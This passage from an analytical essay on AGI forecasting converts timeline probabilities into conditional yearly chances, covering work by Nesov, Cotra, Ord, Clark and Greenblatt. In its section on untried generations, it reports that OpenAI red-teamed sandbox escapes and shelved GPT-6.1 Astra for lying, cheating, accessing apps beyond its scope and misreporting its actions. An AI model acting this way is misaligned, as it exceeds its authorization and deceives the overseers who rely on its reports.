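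Nesov has since suggested that models in 2031 might use 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, compared with about 10²⁷ in 2026 and 3 × 10²⁶ for the largest in 2024. That would be 2.8 tenfold steps between 2024 and 2031, while his 2025 forecast implies about 2.2. Applying that forecast's chances to 2.8 steps raises the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 from 36% to between 43% and 50%, depending on whether the third step has a 22% or a 34% chance. An error in the compute forecast can therefore change the result as much as the chance assigned to each step.

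The choice of measure also matters. Nesov roughly estimates that the largest practical models had two trillion parameters in 2025 and 20 trillion in 2026, and will have 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. These tenfold steps take one year, then two, then four, and he thinks each might bring a similar amount of progress. If each step had a 20% chance (an invented figure) of producing some capability, the chance per year would fall from 20% to 11% and then 5%.

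Nesov counts physical quantities and leaves out most gains from better algorithms because he thinks many of those gains don't accumulate. If a farm grows ten times more apples one year, ten times more oranges the next and ten times more pears the year after, its total fruit hasn't grown a thousandfold. A reader replied that most improvements he could think of still help at larger scales, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If the reader is right, counting raw compute leaves out a good part of the progress.

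### What slower growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connected compute growth to METR's measure. In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments that also need compute. Under steady growth this gives

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute,

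where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective training compute rises by 1%, and r is the growth rate of algorithms divided by that of experimental compute. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons. They use values of about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for r, which means that ten times as much compute makes the horizon nearly eight times as long.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are the same but the amount of compute varies. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with compute in roughly straight lines with similar slopes, though the lines flattened somewhat at the top. They don't consider this evidence decisive.

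They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The 50% horizon then reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than the plain trend suggests. Horizons for longer tasks or stricter success rates are delayed more because more of the improvement has to happen after compute growth slows. If the flattening in the test is real, even a one-week horizon at 50% is delayed by seven years instead of two.

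The model assumes that a shortage of compute, not of researchers, limits progress on algorithms. It therefore rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster without more hardware. Including human researchers changes little, since halving compute growth would still slow the growth of horizons by about 45%, but including AI researchers could change much more. The model's data end in 2025, and horizons have since doubled about every four months, which is eightfold growth a year. Compute would have to grow about tenfold a year for the equation to match that rate, but Nesov estimates two- to fourfold growth. Something other than compute has probably sped up progress, and it might also reduce the slowdown.

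### Odd jumps in Cotra's 2022 forecast

Converting a forecast to conditional chances can reveal claims that its author didn't intend. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra published cumulative chances for transformative AI. She meant, roughly, AI that can automate enough AI research to speed up progress many times over. The table shows her figures as conditional chances, counting 2022 to 2026 as four years.

| Period | Cumulative chance at the end | Points per year | Conditional chance per year |
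|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2026 | 10% | 2.5 | 2.6% |
| 2026–2030 | 15% | 1.25 | 1.4% |
| 2030–2036 | 35% | 3.3 | 4.4% |
| 2036–2040 | 50% | 3.75 | 6.3% |
| 2040–2050 | 60% | 1 | 2.2% |

The cumulative figures look reasonable, but the yearly chance nearly halves after 2026, then triples after 2030. One reader plotted the figures and called the dip unjustified. He suggested lowering the 2026 figure from 10% to 5%, which would make the yearly chance 1.3% up to 2026 and 2.7% from 2026 to 2030. Another reader proposed moving the 10% to 2027 or 2028. Cotra agreed that 10% by 2026 looked a bit high and said she was tempted to move it.

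Some readers didn't want to smooth the numbers. One pointed out that growth in compute might hit a limit before 2026, which could justify an early bump. Another warned against adjusting a figure for consistency if that meant losing the intuition behind it. Conversion shows that two figures imply something odd, but the forecaster has to decide whether to change one and, if so, which.

Readers also questioned the steep fall after 2040. Cotra defended it with an argument much like Nesov's, that spending was rising quickly from a low base and by the 2040s or 2050s would be too high to keep growing at that pace. One critic agreed that growth would slow, but said such a sharp fall made sense only if Cotra was quite sure the slowdown would happen around 2040.

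Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of AGI is 12% a year while compute grows quickly and 4% a year after it slows. If the slowdown is certain to begin in 2031, the yearly chance drops from 12% to 4% that year. If the slowdown is equally likely to begin in 2029, 2031 or 2033, the same drop takes five years, from 12% in 2028 to about 9% in 2029 and 2030, about 6.5% in 2031 and 2032, and 4% from 2033.

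### How sharp a peak the evidence supports

Toby Ord goes further in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), arguing that everyone should spread their forecast over a wide range of dates. Informed people disagree so much that a narrow forecast requires great confidence that the others are wrong, and many of these informed people have broad forecasts. The world could also change a great deal by 2035. A burst bubble might have ruined today's leading AI companies, or a Chinese invasion of Taiwan might have cut off the supply of chips. Either would disrupt a forecast based on steady growth in compute.

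Ord uses an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050. The forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% in later terms. The probability falls by nearly two thirds from the second term to the third. But if we assume for each term that the AI has not arrived before it begins, the chances for the first three terms are 28%, 49% and 35%, a much gentler decline. Much of the apparent peak arises because the AI will probably have arrived before the third term begins.

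Ord's own median date is 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. He gives it a 10% chance of arriving within three years, about 20% within five and 90% within 100. These figures imply that if it has not yet arrived, its chance of arriving in a given year is 3.5% at first, about 6% around 2030, 6.5% from then until 2038, and less than 2% on average for the rest of the 100 years.

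Even this broad forecast therefore gives a higher yearly chance in the 2030s than later, and that chance isn't far below the 8% in Nesov's 2025 forecast. Nesov and Ord disagree more about later years, although they define their targets differently. Nesov left a 20% chance that AGI would arrive after 2045 or not at all, while Ord leaves 10% for more than a century from now.

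## Clark's 2028 deadline for AI that builds its successor

Nesov and Ord both allow for AGI to arrive long after the years they think most likely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, set a much firmer deadline. In *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), an essay from May, he gave about a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, and 30% for 2027. If this hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he wrote, we will have found "some fundamental deficiency" in current technology, and people will have to invent something new.

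### What would count as success

Clark's target is AI research and development with no humans involved. Near the start of the essay he describes a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and near the end he describes a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) that "is able to" train one. Neither description requires a company to let the AI do it. Clark also doesn't specify how much better the successor must be, how long the work may take or what it may cost.

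A model that could train a slightly better successor without help, but took three times as long as a team of people using AI, would seem to meet Clark's definition. It would not meet Greenblatt's, under which a company could fire its human researchers and slow down by only about 5%. Part of the gap between Clark's 60% and Greenblatt's figure of a bit below 30% for the same date therefore comes from the difference in definitions.

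Clark expected a model well short of the frontier to train its successor within a year or two. Doing this at the frontier is harder because those models cost far more and depend on many people working extremely hard. A forecaster scoring his 60% estimate has to rule out the smaller demonstration now.

### Strong evidence on engineering, weak evidence on ideas

Clark drew his evidence mainly from public tests. These are the clearest trends he reported:

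| Test | What the AI has to do | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix real software problems | 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-bench | Build systems for machine-learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Anthropic's training task | Make the training code of a small model run faster | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) |

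On the last task, Anthropic expects a person to need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Clark also cited METR's time horizons and the growing ability of AI systems to manage other AI systems. AI did less well on PostTrainBench, where it has to improve small language models through further training. The best systems scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions human developers made.

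All this supports his claim that AI can now automate much, and perhaps all, of the engineering in AI development. But the tests have clear scores, and someone else chose the problems. Clark replies that AI research needs few brilliant ideas, because researchers mostly make a working system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. Even a fairly uncreative AI could therefore improve itself, though more slowly than one with new ideas.

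He had little evidence that AI could supply those ideas. Mathematicians had used a Google model on about 700 of Erdős's problems and got 13 solutions, only one of which they found interesting. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had astonished experts with the 37th move of one game. Clark considered it a slightly bad sign that, ten years later, nothing more impressive had replaced that move as the standard example of AI creativity. Because of his doubts about creativity, he gave 2027 only a 30% chance.

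The AI researcher Herbie Bradley expected a smaller change from the same evidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) reports that he expects models to take over the work of junior researchers, but not "research taste and creativity" or the planning of a long research programme. Clark replied that he was very confident about engineering but had little evidence on paradigm-shifting ideas.

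Another reader estimated that the best researchers he knew spent 20% of their time carrying out work and 80% choosing what to work on. If AI did the first part instantly and gave no help with the second, those researchers would work only 1.25 times as fast. A further objection was that an AI working alone has to compete with teams of people who use the same AI. If these teams stay even slightly better, companies will keep them, and outsiders may never see whether the AI could have done the work without them.

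### The chance for 2028, and for the years after it

Clark gave 30% "for" 2027, which The Decoder took to mean by 2027. We can read it as the chance of success by the end of 2027. (He didn't expect it in 2026, so a figure for 2027 alone would be almost the same.) The total then rises by 30 points in 2028, from the 70% of futures in which 2027 ended without success. The conditional chance for 2028 is

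(0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 43%.

A forecaster who applied that 43% to 2029 and again to 2030 would get a 77% chance of success by the end of 2029 and 87% by the end of 2030. Clark's remark rules this out, because if a miss in 2028 shows that current methods aren't enough, the chance for 2029 has to drop sharply.

Taken literally, Clark's forecast resembles the desk with a locked compartment. Of ten equally likely drawers, three belong to 2027, three to 2028 and four are locked. The chance of success is 30% in 2027, 43% in 2028 if 2027 fails, and zero after that. But people might still invent what is missing. If we assume, for illustration, that they have a 10% chance each year of inventing it and building the system, the total probability would reach 64% by the end of 2029 and 68% by the end of 2030.

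Clark does repeat a constant figure elsewhere in the essay, when he worries about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. He calculates that a technique that is 99.9% accurate would be about 95% accurate after 50 generations of AI building AI, and only about 60% after 500. That is right if each generation brings a new and independent 0.1% risk. Suppose instead that the technique has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that causes failure in a tenth of generations, and otherwise always works. The risk in the first generation is still 0.1%, but the technique now has a 99% chance of lasting 500 generations. (The calculation assumes that the figure stays the same as the systems become more capable, and Clark's larger worry is that it won't.)

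### Testing the remark with Bayes' rule

How much we learn from a missed deadline depends on how sure Clark was beforehand that current methods could eventually produce the capability without a new human invention. He gives no figure for this, so we made up the ones used here. We also assume that nobody invents a substitute for current methods by the end of 2028, so the deadline can be met only if current methods are enough.

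Suppose he is 70% sure. The methods suffice in 700 of 1,000 possible futures, and his 60% forecast means that they succeed by the end of 2028 in 600 of them. If the methods suffice, they therefore have an 86% chance of delivering on time and a 14% chance of being late. The deadline passes without success in 400 futures, made up of the 300 in which the methods can't work and the 100 in which they need longer. By Bayes' rule,

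P(methods suffice | miss) = (0.7 × 1/7) ÷ (0.7 × 1/7 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 25%.

If he is 90% sure, the methods suffice in 900 futures and again succeed on time in 600, so their chance of delivering on time is only 67%. The 400 misses now consist of 300 late successes and 100 futures in which the methods can't work:

P(methods suffice | miss) = (0.9 × 1/3) ÷ (0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 75%.

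He would then still think the methods were probably good enough. If S is the initial chance that the methods suffice, missing the deadline changes it to (S − 0.6) ÷ 0.4. The last column of the table assumes that, if the methods suffice, their conditional chance of success is the same in 2029 as in 2028.

| Chance that current methods suffice | Chance they deliver by the end of 2028, if they suffice | Chance they suffice, after a miss | Total chance of success by the end of 2029 |
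|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 64% | 94% | 10% | 64% |
| 70% | 86% | 25% | 68% |
| 90% | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 60% | 100% | 77% |

The 77% from repeating Clark's 43% is correct only for someone who is certain that the methods suffice, and who would therefore learn nothing about them from a missed deadline. A missed deadline would make Clark 90% sure of a deficiency only if he believed beforehand that sufficient methods had at least a 94% chance of delivering by the end of 2028.

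Clark doesn't argue for this timing in particular, and his evidence that AI is improving is much stronger than his evidence for the year in which it will have improved enough. One could still defend that much certainty if engineering is already automated and only creativity is missing, on the grounds that models will either become creative with another two years of growth or never do so by current methods.

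### Other ways to miss the deadline

Slower progress is the simplest alternative. In the calculation with METR's trend, a model could reliably do tasks that take a person a working month by April 2028 if time horizons doubled every four months, and by September 2029 if they doubled every seven. Clark's deadline lies between the two dates, so a moderate slowdown could cause a miss even if the methods had no basic fault. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, Greenblatt wrote that a year of steady but slower progress would lower his estimate of the chance of full automation before 2029, but would also make him more confident that current methods would lead to very powerful AI within 15 years.

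Companies might also train fewer generations than Clark expected, because of limited money or chips, regulation, or safety concerns. He didn't make his forecast conditional on avoiding these constraints, so he presumably allowed for some delay, but he didn't say how much.

The capability could also exist without the public knowing. A company might keep the model for its own use, or never test whether it can train its successor. For a frontier model, that test means giving it a full training run, and Nesov put the cost of the largest training systems in 2026 at $22–35 billion. Few companies would let a model run such a system unsupervised to settle a forecast. They would be more likely to test parts of the work, and people would then disagree about whether success on those parts shows that the model can do the whole job.

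That would be a dispute about the definition, and one could also arise if humans made a few small decisions during the run. Google DeepMind and OpenAI already use different thresholds for AI that does AI research. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, notes that DeepMind listed its Gemini 4 Argon model as below both of its thresholds, and estimates about a 31% chance that DeepMind will report crossing one before the end of 2027. OpenAI has rated a released model "High" for self-improvement, the level below "Critical". Because the companies' thresholds differ, comparing these ratings can't establish which company is closer to Clark's target.

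### When the missing generation was never tried

If nobody trains a generation, or nobody tests it for the capability, the forecaster has no result for it and shouldn't count it as a failed trial. Similarly, a year in which companies train nothing new provides little evidence about what their methods could do.

Several companies lost some training time in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model got limited internet access in September through a configuration error. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. In August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement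 learning environments for several weeks. It has since released new models, including Opus 5.5.

These interruptions were too short to explain a miss in 2028. OpenAI's September pause lasted less than a month. If every leading company lost a full month, and Clark's 30 percentage points for 2028 were spread evenly over the year, his total would fall by 2.5 points to 57.5%. After a miss, someone who had been 70% sure of the methods would then be (70 − 57.5) ÷ 42.5, or 29%, sure of them, instead of 25%.

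The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra was a different kind of gap, because OpenAI had already trained it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was expected to improve greatly on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks without human help. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI held it back because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Since the reported problem was the model's behavior, the cancellation doesn't show that it failed to reach a capability.

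This gap was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving the earlier version. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that this is the first model it has deployed externally at the High level for self-improvement. Because the statement covers only external deployment, GPT-6.1 Astra or another internal model may have reached that level first. If a generation means a large step, the move from 6 to 6.2 is probably less than one generation, so forecasters lost some information about timing but not a whole trial.

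Leaving out internal models can also distort a trend. thezvi points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump in capability with no lasting change in the rate of progress. With the internal models included, a single jump no longer fit, and the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate.

A long pause would matter much more than the short ones so far. Return to the forecaster who is 70% sure of current methods and thinks they have an 86% chance of delivering on time if they suffice. Suppose she now sees a 30% chance (again invented) that a pause will stop everyone from training the necessary generation before 2029. The chance of delivery if the methods suffice falls to 0.7 × 86%, or 60%. Her forecast for the deadline must fall as well, to 0.7 × 60%, or 42%. She can't keep the old 60% forecast alongside the new chance of delivery unless she is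 certain that the methods suffice. If all she learns is that the deadline passed, then

P(methods suffice | miss) = (0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3) = 0.28 ÷ 0.58 = 48%.

She can do better if she finds out whether anyone trained the generation.

| What she knows at the end of 2028 | Chance that current methods suffice |
|---|---|
| Only that the deadline passed | 48% |
| A company trained and tested the necessary generation, and it failed | 25% |
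| Nobody trained the necessary generation | 70% |

The last row assumes that a pause is equally likely whether or not the methods suffice. That is doubtful, because companies have paused after their models did alarming things, and more capable models can do more of them. The missing results may therefore well be the strongest. If a pause had a 40% chance when the methods suffice and a 20% chance when they don't, learning that a pause had happened would raise her confidence from 70% to 82%.

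### Clark's revision in October

Clark brought his forecast forward within half a year. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) quotes his newsletter, where he wrote that full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one, was now more likely to become possible in 2027. He had previously thought 2028 more likely. He gave no new percentages in the quoted statement, so he could mean that 2027 has a more than 50% chance, or only that it is now the most likely single year.

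Clark's memory of the old forecast also shows how easily different kinds of probability get mixed up. In May he gave a 30% chance that such an AI would first arrive by the end of 2027 and a 30% chance that it would first arrive in 2028. The chance for 2028 was clearly higher, at 43%, only if the AI had not arrived by the end of 2027.

One reason for the change was that AI had produced results in mathematics that looked creative. Another was TasteVal, a test by P-Zero Research of how well AI chooses experiments and interprets the results. According to Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026), each of 20 models received eight problems from AI development, such as selecting training data, and proposed experiments. The same coding agent ran every model's experiments and returned the results. The researchers compared the models with the best attempts of 24 human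 specialists.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the human result with less than half the computing power for experiments. The best models' efficiency by this measure had doubled every three months since December 2025 (estimated range: 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before that. But the researchers found no similar acceleration in the quality of the final results, which doubled every 14.6 months.

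TasteVal therefore tests only part of the skill that Clark had found missing in May. The models didn't have to decide which problem was worth studying, train a new AI or change their own design. The problems also gave quick, easily checked results, so they were closer to the engineering that AI already did well than to a year-long research programme.

Moving the forecast earlier makes a miss in 2027 more informative. On the May figures, someone who was 70% confident in current methods would drop to (70 − 30) ÷ 70, or 57%, if 2027 ended without success. If the chance for 2027 were 45% (an invented figure), the same miss would lower her confidence to (70 − 45) ÷ 55, or about 45%. If the total for the end of 2028 stayed at 60%, a miss by then would still leave her at 25%.

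### Anthropic's "powerful AI" by early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, before Clark's 2028 deadline. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and could work on its own for days or weeks. There would be enough computing power to run millions of copies of it. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

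Greenblatt found that the strength of the claim varied: Anthropic wrote "we expect" in its blog post about its recommendations, but "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" in the document it submitted. In Redwood Research's post, he assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic meant about a 50% chance. He also turned the description into three tests of whether AI could automate nearly all AI research, nearly all remote scientific work at most companies or laboratories in the relevant fields, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. He would consider the prediction false if AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

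He gave it about a 6% chance, mainly because it required progress much faster than the trend. To see what would have to happen, he compressed the AI 2027 scenario so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027. In that timeline, AI makes research engineers almost three times as productive by June 2026 and about five times as productive by September. By then it also completes most engineering tasks that would take people many months. It automates engineering by December and nearly all AI research by February 2027.

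Some evidence from 2026 puts AI behind that timeline, and some puts it ahead. OpenAI's agents were completing only 35% of the company's research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, far short of success on most tasks that take many months. But Lifland and colleagues derived a speed-up of about 70% in overall AI progress from METR's investigation of Anthropic. Greenblatt had estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up progress by only about that much, so by his conversion Anthropic would be ahead of the timeline's fivefold figure. The conversion is rough, AI may be helping with more than engineering, and the low end of METR's range would imply a much smaller effect. Greenblatt's extension of METR's trend also proved too slow. It put the 80% horizon at three hours by the end of 2026, but the best model had passed that by May.

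Greenblatt decided in advance how both sides should respond if the outcome fell between his expectation and the compressed timeline. He would move his dates earlier, and he thought Anthropic should probably move its dates later. Planning these updates is more useful than waiting for July 2027, because one missed deadline wouldn't prove much. A miss has a 50% chance if Anthropic's assumed probability is right and a 94% chance if Greenblatt's 6% is right. For someone who gives the two views equal weight, a miss would lower the weight on Anthropic's view from 50% to 35%.

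In March 2025, Amodei made a shorter-term prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within a year. Greenblatt judged in late 2025 that the 90% figure hadn't come true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, so even at Anthropic the prediction seems to have been at least eight months early. Greenblatt didn't think the share of code written by AI was a good measure, because AI can write most of the lines without making people much more productive.

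By June, Anthropic was also more guarded about AI that builds its own successor. It wrote that "we are not there yet" and that such AI was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions were ready for. Its timeline of AI development lists the stage at which models build and train themselves as "20XX?". Powerful AI and self-improving AI have different definitions, so this didn't formally withdraw the earlier prediction. But Greenblatt's version of "powerful AI" would have to automate nearly all AI research, so leaving the date of that stage open is hard to reconcile with a confident forecast for early 2027.

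### OpenAI's research intern

Clark had cited OpenAI's goal of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 as a sign of where the industry was heading. On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had met the goal. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company describes the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities.

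So OpenAI met its deadline by its own measure, but whether it met anyone else's depends on the wording. FutureSearch's stricter milestone required the system to be "autonomous", and FutureSearch gave a 43% chance that the announcement satisfied it. (The match with Clark's 43% is a coincidence.) The announcement has already happened, so this uncertainty will remain until someone settles what "autonomous" means.

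A forecaster can still learn from a disputed result by weighting her forecast under each possible answer by that answer's probability. Suppose she would give OpenAI's next target a 40% chance if the intern passed the strict test, and 20% if it didn't. With a 43% chance that it passed, her forecast should be 0.43 × 40% + 0.57 × 20%, or about 29%. Philosophers call this Jeffrey conditionalization, after Richard Jeffrey.

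That next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, nine months before Clark's deadline. When OpenAI made the date public in 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said of the company's dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them", and Greenblatt couldn't tell how much of the date was prediction and how much was ambition. OpenAI chose the goal for the intern, took the measurements and announced the result. Outsiders who want to score the 2028 target will need to agree beforehand on which tasks the researcher must complete, how much human help it may have and who will check.
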